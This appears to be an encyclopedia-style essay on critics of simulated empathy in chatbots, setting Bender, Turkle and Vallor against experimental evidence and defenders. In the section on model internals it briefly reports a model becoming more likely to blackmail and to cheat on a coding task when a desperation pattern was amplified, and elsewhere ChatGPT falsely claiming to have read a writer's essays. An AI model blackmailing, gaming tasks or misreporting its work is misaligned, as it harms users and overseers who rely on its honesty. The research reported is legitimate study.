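# Critics of simulated empathy in chatbots: Sherry Turkle, Shannon Vallor and Emily Bender

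## What a chatbot's sympathetic reply is, and what its critics deny

Simulated empathy is text from a chatbot that reads as empathic, whether or not the chatbot has any empathy. In a typical case, a user writes "My father died last week and I wasn't there", and the chatbot replies that it is so sorry and that it is here for them. Nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Some use general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, and others use companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends, partners or confidants.

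Some critics hold that a chatbot's sympathetic replies are a performance and that they harm the people who accept them. The best known are the linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Sherry Turkle and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Their objections differ in ways that are easier to see once the reader knows how a chatbot produces these replies.

### How the reply comes about

The core of the chatbot is a large language model, a program that developers train to continue text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides this work into stages. In one of them, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months. At each point in a text, the model predicts what comes next. The training procedure compares the prediction with what the human author wrote and adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to improve later predictions.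 The training text includes condolence letters, forum threads about grief and novels with deathbed scenes, so by the end the model gives high probability to the sort of thing people write after news of a death.

A model in that state might continue the bereaved user's sentence in the user's own voice, with a paragraph about the funeral. Developers turn the model into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on sample conversations with good answers, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the procedure rewards outputs of the kind they prefer and penalises the rest. The model's replies become warm partly because people like warmth and partly because companies ask for it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes the default style of its models as "warm, empathetic, and helpful".

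*The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the model's basic operation as calculating what is most likely to come next. Given the user's message, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again with the longer text. Once the reply begins with "I'm", "so" is a likely next word, followed by "sorry". The choice usually involves some chance, so the same message may get a differently worded condolence another time.

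Chatbots' sympathetic replies vary more in wording than in structure. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) broke replies to distressed Reddit posts into ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling or giving advice. Most of the models' replies began by restating the person's situation and validating the feeling, sometimes with an expression of sorrow, and then alternated advice and information with more reassurance. In the first of two studies, this template fitted 83–90% of replies from three models and 40% of replies from people with a background in psychology. In the second, with newer models, it fitted 60–83% of the AI replies and 6% of well-liked comments by Reddit users. The bereavement example is unusual in offering help, since phrases such as "I'm here for you" appeared in at most 11% of any model's replies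 in the first study.

The model contains more than word counts. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, had one of the company's models write stories about 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "loving" pattern became active before and during the sympathetic reply. Artificially strengthening some of the other patterns changed what the model did, so those patterns are more than a by-product. Anthropic adds that none of this settles whether the model feels anything. The patterns also mostly encode the emotion relevant to the passage at hand, not a lasting state of the model, whereas a friend's sorrow about the father would normally outlast the conversation.

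### Three kinds of empathy

The psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science that, when it comes to empathy, "everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees". Much of the quarrel over chatbots comes from this disagreement, since one side may mean accurate understanding and the other shared pain. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is feeling something of what the other person feels. Empathic concern is caring how things go for the other person and being moved to help.

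The reply to the bereaved user displays something of each. It treats the message as news of a loss, which shows modest cognitive empathy, and a longer reply would probably pick out the regret in "I wasn't there". "I'm so sorry" is the conventional sign of affective empathy, and "I'm here for you" of empathic concern. The latter is true in the thin sense that the chatbot will still be available at two in the morning. But a system can display these responses without having them. If it reliably gets people's feelings right, it has at least a good part of what cognitive empathy requires, however it manages it. Affective empathy requires that something be felt, and concern requires that the user's fate matter to whatever produced the words, neither of which the text of the reply can establish.

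Readers seem to notice some of this. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked 641 people to rate relationship advice on five-point scales. Half the advice came from GPT-4 and half from human writers. The AI advice scored higher for seeming to detect the other person's emotional state (4.08 against 3.56) and for seeming motivated to engage with them (4.23 against 3.92). The two did not differ reliably on whether the author seemed to have experienced similar emotions or situations. Even raters who knew they were reading AI text gave it 3.23 out of 5 on that question, slightly towards agreement. The texts were not typical, however, because the experimenters had picked those that earlier judges found most human.

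### ELIZA

People confided in chatbots long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements back as prompts. In his published sample conversation, the user types "My father" and the program returns "Your father". Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes this episode from his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Weizenbaum was alarmed that brief contact with a simple program led ordinary people to treat it as if it understood them, and that some psychiatrists went on to seriously propose automated therapy. He came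 to argue that people should not hand certain tasks, including therapy, to computers even if computers could perform them. ELIZA's replies were hardly good enough to pass for a good listener's, but today's systems can produce replies that are.

### The evidence that people like the replies

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants. They wrote ten short first-person accounts of life events, five happy and five painful, and had a version of GPT-4, now several generations old, write five replies to each. In the third experiment, the human replies came from five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Each of the 247 participants read an account with one AI reply and one human reply, rated both for compassion on a five-point scale, and chose the better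 reply.

About half the participants did not know which replies came from the AI and which came from crisis responders. They rated the AI replies 0.83 points higher on average and chose them 74% of the time. The other half saw correct labels. They rated the AI replies 0.38 points higher on average and chose them 62% of the time. Across both groups, the AI replies averaged 4.08 and the crisis responders' replies averaged 3.47. The difference was larger for the painful accounts than for the happy ones.

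Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two reviews with similar results. In one, all 19 measured effects favoured AI, and in the other, 13 of 15 studies did. The effect of labelling a text as AI-written is less settled. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) conclude from their review in *AI-Generated Empathy* that people rate a text as less empathic when they believe it came from AI, and that they prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it. Festor and colleagues found little sign that the label lowers ratings.

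Thornton (2026) offers a deflationary explanation in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*. Thornton thinks a language model's condolences are something like an average of human sympathy. When many people guess the weight of an animal at a fair, the average beats most of the individual guesses because their errors cancel out. In a similar way, the model blends what a great many people have written, and the clumsy parts cancel out. The template fits this explanation well. If Thornton is right, the human writing in the training data can explain the high scores without any special sensitivity in the machine.

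The scores also have limits. The raters were reading about someone else's trouble, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to people who receive the replies themselves. The crisis responders had trained for telephone calls, where they can ask a question or stay quiet, but here they had to type one message to a stranger who would never answer. A single message also can't show how well someone would be supported in the fifth week of grief. Quartz makes this point about therapy, where the bond between therapist and patient takes many sessions to build, and cites a pooled analysis of 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients in which that bond was one of the most consistent predictors of whether treatment worked.

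The objection that raters prefer chatbots' replies because they are longer is more doubtful. In a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with physicians on Reddit, health professionals judged 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, and only 4.6% of the physicians'. The chatbot's answers had a median length of 211 words, against 52 for the physicians', and Quartz attributes the chatbot's advantage to this difference. Length may well explain much of that gap, but it cannot fully explain why raters prefer chatbots' replies. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, the human writers and GPT-4 Turbo both averaged 234 words, and raters still preferred the model, by 4.18 to 3.71.

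For the critics, the most important limit is that a blind rating cannot detect whether anyone meant a sentence or cared about its reader. A blind rater scores only the text, so the same sentence would have to get the same score whether it came from a grieving friend or a chatbot. The crisis-line experiment shows that simulated empathy can be very good of its kind, and a critic can accept every number in it.

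### What the critics deny

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that joins word forms by probability without reference to meaning. Sherry Turkle, who has spent decades at MIT studying people's relationships with computers, calls a machine's performance of empathy "pretend empathy". Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, describes AI as a mirror that reflects recorded human expression without having the experience behind it.

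Applied to the reply about the father, their criticism contains three denials.

- **Nobody means the words.** A friend who writes "I'm so sorry" intends the reader to recognise her sorrow. On Bender's view no such intention lies behind the chatbot's sentence, and the reader supplies the speaker.
- **Nobody cares.** This is the centre of Turkle's criticism. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, put it bluntly at a Harvard panel: "there's no one who cares about you", the Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* quotes her as saying.
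- **Nothing there understands what is morally at stake.** "I wasn't there" might be a confession, a request for forgiveness or a complaint about a cancelled flight. Someone with moral understanding would see that it matters which, and that quick reassurance could be wrong if the user did let their father down. Vallor doubts that a mirror can see any of this.

One of these denials can be true while another is false. A hotel clerk who says "I'm sorry for your loss" means the words but may not care. A small child may care a great deal about a crying parent without understanding what it is to have missed a death. So even a successful argument that language models grasp meaning would not refute Turkle's point, and evidence of something like concern inside a model would not show that it has moral understanding.

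The claim that chatbots harm users is also separate and needs its own evidence. A chatbot could do people good even if all three denials were true of it, just as a novel can console a reader its author never knew. A human friend could do damage by constantly agreeing, even if all three were false. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models to sound warmer and found that their error rate on factual and medical questions rose by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase was almost 12 points when the user's message expressed sadness. This is a reason to worry about what a chatbot might tell a grieving user, though the experiment involved no grieving users. By contrast, *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges serious pitfalls but proposes that AI expressions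 of empathy could improve human welfare, partly because they lack the biases that make people sympathise more readily with some sufferers than with others.

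## Bender and colleagues: words of feeling without a speaker

The claim that nobody means a chatbot's condolences goes back to two papers that Emily Bender co-wrote before ChatGPT existed. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), argued that a program trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. The second paper, published a year later, explained why readers find meaning in the output anyway. Both apply fairly directly to a chatbot's sympathy, though neither is about grief or comfort.

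### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. People normally produce a form with a communicative intent, such as to convey a fact, make a request or simply be sociable. They define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, between expressions E and communicative intents I. Each pair (e, i) in M consists of an expression e and an intent i that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

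Conventional meaning is the meaning an expression keeps in every context. "I'm so sorry" has much the same conventional meaning at a graveside and after a spilled drink, but the speaker is offering sympathy in one case and an apology in the other. The listener works out the intent from the conventional meaning, the situation and some guesses about the speaker's mind. Conventional meanings also connect words to things outside language, since we can check a sentence's truth against the world. A program given only expressions has no access to those things.

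Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is brilliant at spotting statistical patterns. Once it can predict how B will answer A, it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

At first this may well work. The evening chatter between A and B is mostly social, so O only has to produce coherent text. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts. O has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may accept the reply as meaningful, but only because A supplies all of its meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O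 fails here because it cannot connect words to objects.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, even in principle, and that more text would not help. They compare this to training a model on all the Java code on GitHub and then asking it to run a program. The code does not show what happens when a computer executes it.

Condolences resemble the exchanges in which the octopus succeeds. A user who tells a chatbot that their father has died and reads "I'm so sorry" is roughly in A's position after the catapult message, because the reply is fitting but may come from something that doesn't know what a father is. The argument therefore implies that a chatbot can express sympathy well without understanding, not that its sympathy will be clumsy.

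The bear example is a poorer guide to current systems. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give usable advice. They also learn from more than form, because developers train them on human feedback and often on images. Bender and Koller allow that photos, or signs of whether a conversation succeeded, could teach a system some meaning. Their strict conclusion therefore applies to models trained only on text and doesn't settle how much meaning a finished chatbot has learned.

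### How the reader supplies the speaker

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means involving chance), Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that it produces text without any intent to communicate, and without a model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. They reason that its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine cannot do so.

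Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that machine text seems meaningful because of how people read. Human communication depends on guessing what the other person believes, intends and takes for granted. People do this even with a stranger's writing, forming a partial picture of who wrote it and what the writer thinks the two of them share. They read machine text the same way. The bereaved user reads "I'm so sorry" and pictures someone who has taken in the news, or reads "I'm here for you" and pictures someone who has decided to stay. Bender and colleagues call this comprehension an illusion, because only one side of the exchange has any meaning to convey.

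Bender and her colleagues also worry that synthetic text enters conversations without anyone being accountable for it. This matters when the text is close to a promise, such as "I'm here for you". If a friend writes that and then stops answering the phone, she has let the recipient down, and the recipient can tell her so. In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) noted that people are on record as having said things, and that someone whose public commitments turn out false is either lying or misinformed. She asked who or what is accountable for a machine's utterances. A company can answer for its product, perhaps in court, but it never decided to be there for this particular user.

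The 2021 paper ends by warning about programs that believably mimic people. It calls work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development", where developers need to understand the effects in order to block foreseeable harm. This puts the burden of proof on developers of sympathetic chatbots, but does not amount to a ban.

### Therapy and moral verdicts

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have applied the criticism to mental health care on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. In a June 2023 episode with the historian Hannah Zeavin, they discussed the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States. Soon after its helpline staff voted to unionise, the charity had decided to close the helpline and direct people to a chatbot called Tessa. It withdrew Tessa when users reported that the chatbot gave them dieting advice. The episode presents the automation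 of such services as an injustice that most harms people who are already vulnerable.

Tessa doesn't fit the argument about language well, because it began as a scripted program and failed because of the advice it gave. It better supports the point that institutions can use a chatbot as a reason to stop paying people to listen. In slides on synthetic text in medicine, Bender asks when, "if ever", such text is safe, appropriate and desirable. For therapy, the answer depends largely on whether the user would otherwise have reached a person or nobody.

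Comfort often includes a moral judgement, as when a chatbot tells the bereaved user "you did nothing wrong". In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. Users typed in a situation and Delphi returned a short verdict. It labelled killing a bear wrong, but killing a bear to save one's child okay. Human checkers accepted up to 92% of its verdicts.

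In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat and colleagues (2022) objected to training models to make moral judgements at all. They argued that crowd workers' answers describe what people think about a situation, but "it's wrong" reads as a statement of what is right. One line of text also leaves out most of what a moral judgement depends on, and nobody is answerable for the result. Delphi's makers did present it as a model of how people judge, not as an authority. Newer chatbots can ask what happened and give reasons, which weakens the complaint about missing context. The complaint about accountability still applies to "you did nothing wrong", especially if the chatbot has not asked why the user wasn't there.

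### What Bender says the phrase means

In a Medium post of May 2026, Bender corrected some common readings of her work. She wrote that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an argument or a hypothesis. Her target is what people do with the systems. She also accepted that models trained on both images and text may meet the 2020 definition of understanding in a thin way. The following month she told IEEE Spectrum that "stochastic parrot" was not an insult and covered only language models that generate text, according to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*.

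The concession about images probably matters less for sympathy than for coconuts. Pictures can tie the word "coffin" to coffins, but it is harder to see how they would give a system the intention to console someone. Even as a description, the phrase can be tested, because "haphazardly" and "without any reference to meaning" are claims about how the model works and could be inaccurate.

Some AI leaders reply that people are stochastic parrots too. Condolences seem to support them, since hardly anyone invents a new one. Bender answers, in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, that people reuse phrases because they find them meaningful, and do so with communicative intent. On this view, it doesn't matter that chatbots' sympathy follows a template. A friend's "I'm sorry for your loss" may be just as stale, but she chose it because she wanted to say something and this is what people say.

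Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend wording that gives agency to the people who use a system, such as "she used a chatbot and felt comforted" instead of "the chatbot comforted her". They admit that such rephrasings can be clunky. This one does have the advantage of acknowledging that her comfort was real without taking a side in the dispute over whether there was anyone to comfort her.

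### Can words have meaning if nobody means them?

Many philosophers think Bender and her colleagues set too strict a standard for meaning. According to conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. "Postage stamp" is connected to letters, payment and delivery, and someone who grasps those connections can work out what counts as a stamp. "Grief" is connected to death, love, regret and funerals, and a language model captures many of these connections. People who have never lost anyone learn much of what "bereaved" means through such connections. Bender and Koller reply that similarity between words only weakly reflects meaning, because the network of words still has to connect to the world somewhere.

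In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) set out three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' sentences are meaningful, meaningful sentences require communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Bender rejects the first claim. Some philosophers reject the third and treat chatbots as agents with minds. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for people as well as machines, and explain meaning through the history of words instead.

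One of their examples is a doctor who means to text a child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", but sends it by mistake to a nurse, who carries out a test at four. The doctor never intended to tell the nurse anything, yet it would be bizarre to call the nurse's understanding an illusion. A quiz contestant who means to say "cats" but says "rats" has likewise given a wrong answer, not a meaningless one. In both cases the words keep their conventional English meaning.

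Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots' words are meaningful because the model learned them from people's use. During training, the model learns to represent "racket" differently near "tennis" than near "din", and it selects between the two representations when it generates text. Similarly, a chess program's outputs are moves in chess even though the program has no intention of following the rules.

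This seems right about sentences, and it undermines the 2021 claim that readers merely imagine the meaning. It doesn't supply the missing speaker, since Stone and Stojnić do not claim that the chatbot itself means what it outputs. But their view strengthens one criticism. They discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, whom ChatGPT assured that it was reading "every word" of her essays when it had not retrieved them. Only a meaningful sentence can be false, so critics who object that the assurance was false must accept that it had meaning. By the same reasoning, "I'm so sorry" states that the speaker is sorry, and the statement is false if nothing in the chatbot is sorry.

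According to Stone and Stojnić, flattery that serves to keep people using a product is "never going to be good" even if it is true. A company could misuse even sincere sympathy in the same way.

### What is inside the model

Bender's description also makes a claim about how the model works, and there is evidence on this point from Anthropic's 2026 study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers wrote messages in which a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice, and varied only the amount. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the model's internal pattern for "afraid" became stronger and its pattern for "calm" became weaker. Since the rest of the message stayed the same, the model was responding to what the amount implied for the person.

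When the researchers then artificially strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on a programming task it could not solve. Both results are hard to reconcile with "haphazardly stitching", and the first also counts against the claim that the text draws on no model of the reader's situation.

It does not follow that Claude was afraid for the user. A model could need a representation of fear to write about frightened people, just as a doctor can recognise panic in a patient without panicking. The experiments measured what the patterns respond to and what they cause, and both could be the same whether or not the system feels anything. In *How emotions affect LLMs*, Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether a model's emotional computations can even teach us about biological ones.

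A recent mathematical proof is a harder case for anyone who takes "stochastic parrot" to mean "incapable of reasoning". In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Because the conjecture was still open, the model had no accepted proof to copy, and randomly recombined phrases would not pass a check of every line.

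The 2020 argument can accommodate this better than the slogan can. Bender and Koller conceded that code with built-in tests gives a learner some access to what the code means, and a proof checker provides a similar signal. Bender could also reply, as she argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the term "AI" lumps together separate, purpose-built systems and so creates the illusion of one flexible learner. That reply is less convincing here because people use Claude for both proofs and condolences.

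Still, a proof is not evidence that its author feels anything. The checker verifies that each step follows from earlier ones, and it would accept the same lines from an author who cared about nothing. A proof's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it, but the bereaved user may care a great deal whether anyone is behind "I'm so sorry".

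## Turkle: empathy from something with nothing at stake

Sherry Turkle objects when a chatbot says "I'm so sorry" to a user whose father has died, because neither the user nor the father matters to the system. She could accept that the sentence is meaningful and still object for this reason. She calls such a response "pretend empathy", and she calls the closeness people form with machines that perform care "artificial intimacy".

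### The argument in steps

Turkle has made the case in books, essays and interviews. It comes down to six claims:

1. Empathy means putting yourself in someone's place, caring about them and committing to stay. This is a definition.
2. Empathy therefore takes a body, a human life and something to lose, and a chatbot has none of these. The requirement is conceptual, and what chatbots lack is a question of fact.
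3. A chatbot that uses the word "I" is therefore deceiving its user. This is conceptual too, and depends on what counts as deception.
4. The performance comforts people even when they know what it is. This is empirical.
5. People come to accept the performance as enough. This is empirical.
6. They lose practice with the friction of human company. This is empirical.

A reader can accept the definition and reject the predictions, or the reverse.

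Turkle defines empathy in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, her preface to the tenth-anniversary edition of her 2015 book on face-to-face talk. Her definition combines cognitive empathy and empathic concern with a promise about the future. She writes that a chatbot takes no risk in a conversation and has no life in which the user plays a part. She adds that when the user turns away, it doesn't care whether they cook dinner or kill themselves.

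Having something at stake probably matters more here than having a body. A chaplain who has never lost a child can console a parent who has. But she cares how the conversation goes, and she may lie awake afterwards if she said the wrong thing.

In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick quotes Turkle as saying, "Whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception." This claim is harder to defend as it stands, because the narrator of a novel also says "I" without deceiving readers, who know the convention. Turkle answers that chatbots do more than invite us to imagine a person. In The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy*, she says that someone who names a car projects a personality onto it, whereas chatbots "demand to be treated as sentient and caring".

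Gleick's main example supports her. The biologist Richard Dawkins asked Claude what it was like to be Claude, and it answered that it didn't know whether it had an inner life. Dawkins, who knows the philosophical literature on consciousness, still wrote that he totally forgets that such systems are machines. A disclaimer evidently doesn't always work, and banning the first person might not do much either, because most of a chatbot's usual template works without it. For example, "losing a father is hard, and regret is natural" contains no "I".

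### From robot pets to chatbots

Turkle arrived at MIT in the late 1970s and began studying how early personal computers changed people's ideas about themselves. She later turned to what she calls relational artifacts, objects that present themselves as having feelings or caring. The first were Tamagotchis, plastic eggs with a digital creature inside that needed feeding and cleaning. Later ones included Furbies, the robot dog Aibo, and Paro, a robot seal for elderly people. She concluded that people love what they nurture. They care for an object that seems to need care, and come to believe that the affection is mutual.

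In her 2011 book *Alone Together*, Turkle describes Miriam, an elderly woman in a care facility who was depressed after a difficult exchange with her son. Miriam decided that her Paro robot was sad too, stroked it and told it that things were hard. The robot turned its head and purred. Turkle accepts that the moment comforted Miriam, but writes that the robot "understood nothing" and that Miriam "was in fact alone".

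Turkle's worry is more pressing for chatbots than for toys like the Tamagotchi, which at least required its owner to look after it. A chatbot offers care and requires none, so the user gets the feeling of a relationship without any of the work. Turkle had seen the appeal of this well before ChatGPT. In *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy* (August 2018), she recalled a 16-year-old girl who was considering a computer companion, mostly because she had found people so disappointing.

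### The 2026 book and its evidence

*Artificial Intimacy: Who We Become When We Talk to Machines* came out on 29 September 2026. It follows people through the stages of life, from children's first attachments to how adults face death. Turkle, a clinical psychologist and ethnographer, studies people in their own surroundings, mainly through interviews and observation. For this book she spoke to people who use chatbots as confidants, therapists, carers and lovers, according to Hachette's *Artificial Intimacy*.

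She also experimented on herself. Her mother, Harriet, had hidden her cancer from Turkle and died of it in 1968, when the two had begun to grow apart. *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (So, 2026) recounts that Turkle's research associate gave ChatGPT Turkle's memoir and told it to play Harriet. It could bring up family summers at Rockaway and a photograph that had won a baby contest. When Turkle asked whether her mother was safe in the afterlife, it described a quiet, warm morning by the sea. She found the words sentimental and full of clichés, and she knew that nobody was speaking to her. But she couldn't look away, and she went on to ask "Harriet" why she had left Turkle's father.

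At her college reunion in June 2024, Turkle showed her classmates a talking version of ChatGPT. She told it that the reunion was emotionally difficult, and it replied sympathetically in a resonant male voice. She then argued at length that chatbots cannot know or hear us. Over the following days, her classmates asked her to help them put it on their phones.

Both stories are good evidence that knowing what a chatbot is doesn't break its hold. They can't show how common this is, or what it does to people over several years. For those claims Turkle relies on what her interviewees tell her. She says, in MIT News' *Is It a Relationship if No One’s on the Other Side?*, that people become disappointed with other people who don't behave like chatbots. Cole (2026), in *How AI Chatbots Are 'Deskilling' Human Empathy*, quotes the book's version of the mechanism. Talking to a chatbot spares people the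 fatigue of give-and-take and the fear of judgement. As they lose the skills that human company requires, the chatbot looks better still. (Shannon Vallor makes a related argument about moral skills.)

Many of Turkle's interviewees say they use chatbots to practise for a conversation with a boss or a lover. In MIT News' *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn’t Get to Say ‘I’ or ‘Me’*, Turkle calls this a "myth about practice", because a user who enjoys total acceptance has little reason to move on to the real conversation. She may be right, but she is rejecting her interviewees' own account, and interviews alone can't establish who is correct.

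The New York Times made the book an Editor's Choice, and *Kirkus Reviews* and *Publishers Weekly* gave it starred reviews. The sharper objections concern her earlier work. *Kirkus Reviews* (2010) hoped that many of the people in *Alone Together* were "exceptional examples", raising the concern that her subjects may not be representative. *Why Sherry Turkle is so wrong* (2011), a review on the blog idiolect, was by its own description rude about both Turkle and psychoanalysis, which has shaped much of her thinking.

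The promotional text for the new book gives readers better reason for suspicion. According to MIT STS's description of *Artificial Intimacy*, "over 70% of teens" rely on AI for companionship and emotional support. The figure almost certainly comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the non-profit Common Sense Media. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. About half used one a few times a month or more, and a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, a category that included practising conversation and role-play as well as emotional support. Most users still spent more time with real friends. It is therefore wrong to say that over 70% rely on AI, and the share who used it for emotional support must be less than half that. The figure doesn't appear in the American publisher's own description, Hachette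 Book Group's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

### What else might be missing: cost and felt concern

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that empathy is valuable because it takes time and emotional energy. People have limited amounts of both, so someone who spends them on you shows that you matter. A chatbot can offer the same words to millions of users at once, so its attention doesn't single anyone out.

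Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather make a different case, about health care, in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2022). They argue that a clinician needs to feel something for the patient, and that working out the patient's state of mind without such feeling is no substitute. A doctor's emotional response helps direct her attention to what matters to this patient, such as a fear behind a routine question. On their view, better engineering won't remove the obstacle, because AI systems have no feelings to guide them.

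The two arguments have different implications in imaginary cases. A machine with real feelings and unlimited time might satisfy Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, but it would give up nothing by listening, so its attention would lack the value Perry describes. A dutiful nephew who sits by a hospital bed for hours, feeling only boredom, gives up his time but feels no concern. Turkle asks for both the sacrifice and the concern, along with a commitment to come back tomorrow.

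Perry also underplays a drawback of empathy that requires the listener to give something up. Someone who wakes at two in the morning may not want to wake a friend to talk about their grief. A listener who loses nothing makes it possible for that person to talk.

### In defence of simulated empathy

Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom base their argument in *In praise of empathic AI* on the shortage of human empathy. People find empathising tiring and often avoid it, and professionals who do it all day can burn out. AI can express sympathy at any hour without tiring. Inzlicht and his colleagues don't claim that AI feels anything. They ask whether its expressions of sympathy help the recipient, and they treat the possibility that people will come to prefer AI to each other as a risk to manage.

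The most persuasive example is Bloom's, in Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), of an 80-year-old with dementia who has no visitors, partly because the dementia makes conversation difficult. A chatbot would talk to this person for hours, however repetitive the conversation became. Bloom still agrees with Turkle on several points. He says of chatbots that "there's nobody home", that dealing with a real person has intrinsic value, and that people need friends who disagree with them. He also worries about flattery, especially of the young. But he would measure the harm by asking whether people come away from chatbots depressed or suicidal more often than from a therapist, a parent or a friend.

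Turkle gives a political answer in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (Laine Perfas, 2026), saying that the shortage of carers results from cutting funds for therapy and social work while money goes into data centres. This is a fair reply to a health ministry planning for the next decade, but it doesn't do much for a person with dementia who, without the chatbot, would have no one to talk to this evening.

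Another reply is that human carers perform too. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild studied flight attendants for *The Managed Heart* (1983) and named the work of producing feelings for pay "emotional labour". Some attendants put on a warm expression, which she called surface acting, while others tried to feel the warmth. Nurses and crisis-line volunteers do both. People don't conclude that a tired nurse's kindness is worthless because she was distracted. In a book on chatbot companions, described in Kirkus Reviews' *Artificially Yours*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius acknowledges that friendship isn't uniformly deep either.

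This reply weakens Turkle's definition, since much ordinary human sympathy involves no commitment to stay. It does less to weaken her point about stakes. The tired nurse can stop pretending if the patient's condition suddenly worsens, and she can feel ashamed if she misses the change. Her concern has only lapsed for an hour, whereas Turkle claims there was never any concern behind the chatbot's performance. According to a Los Angeles Review of Books extract on her website, Turkle admits that sometimes all the real has going for it is that it is real.

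### Experiments that change only the label

Human sympathy's only advantage over a chatbot's may be that it is real. One way to test whether that matters to the person receiving it is to keep the words the same and change only what people believe about their author.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li, Perry and colleagues (2025) tested whether people value the same kind of reply differently when they believe a human wrote it. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants received AI-generated replies to emotional situations of their own, and some were told that a human had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings, than participants who believed the replies came from AI. The difference held across several models, reply lengths and delays, and came mainly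 from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. Participants who suspected, without prompting, that the supposed human had used AI also gave lower ratings.

The result is compatible with the crisis-line experiment, in which people preferred the AI replies even with correct labels, because that experiment compared different texts. Together, the two results suggest that people value a given reply less when it is labeled as AI, but can still prefer an AI reply if it is well written.

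The label studies are mixed evidence for Turkle's position. They support her view that people want somebody to be behind the words, and they fit Perry's account and that of Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather about equally well. They count against the claim that people already treat pretend empathy as equal to the real thing. But people can accept it as "enough" while knowing it is second best. A single exchange also can't show whether the penalty fades after a year of nightly conversations.

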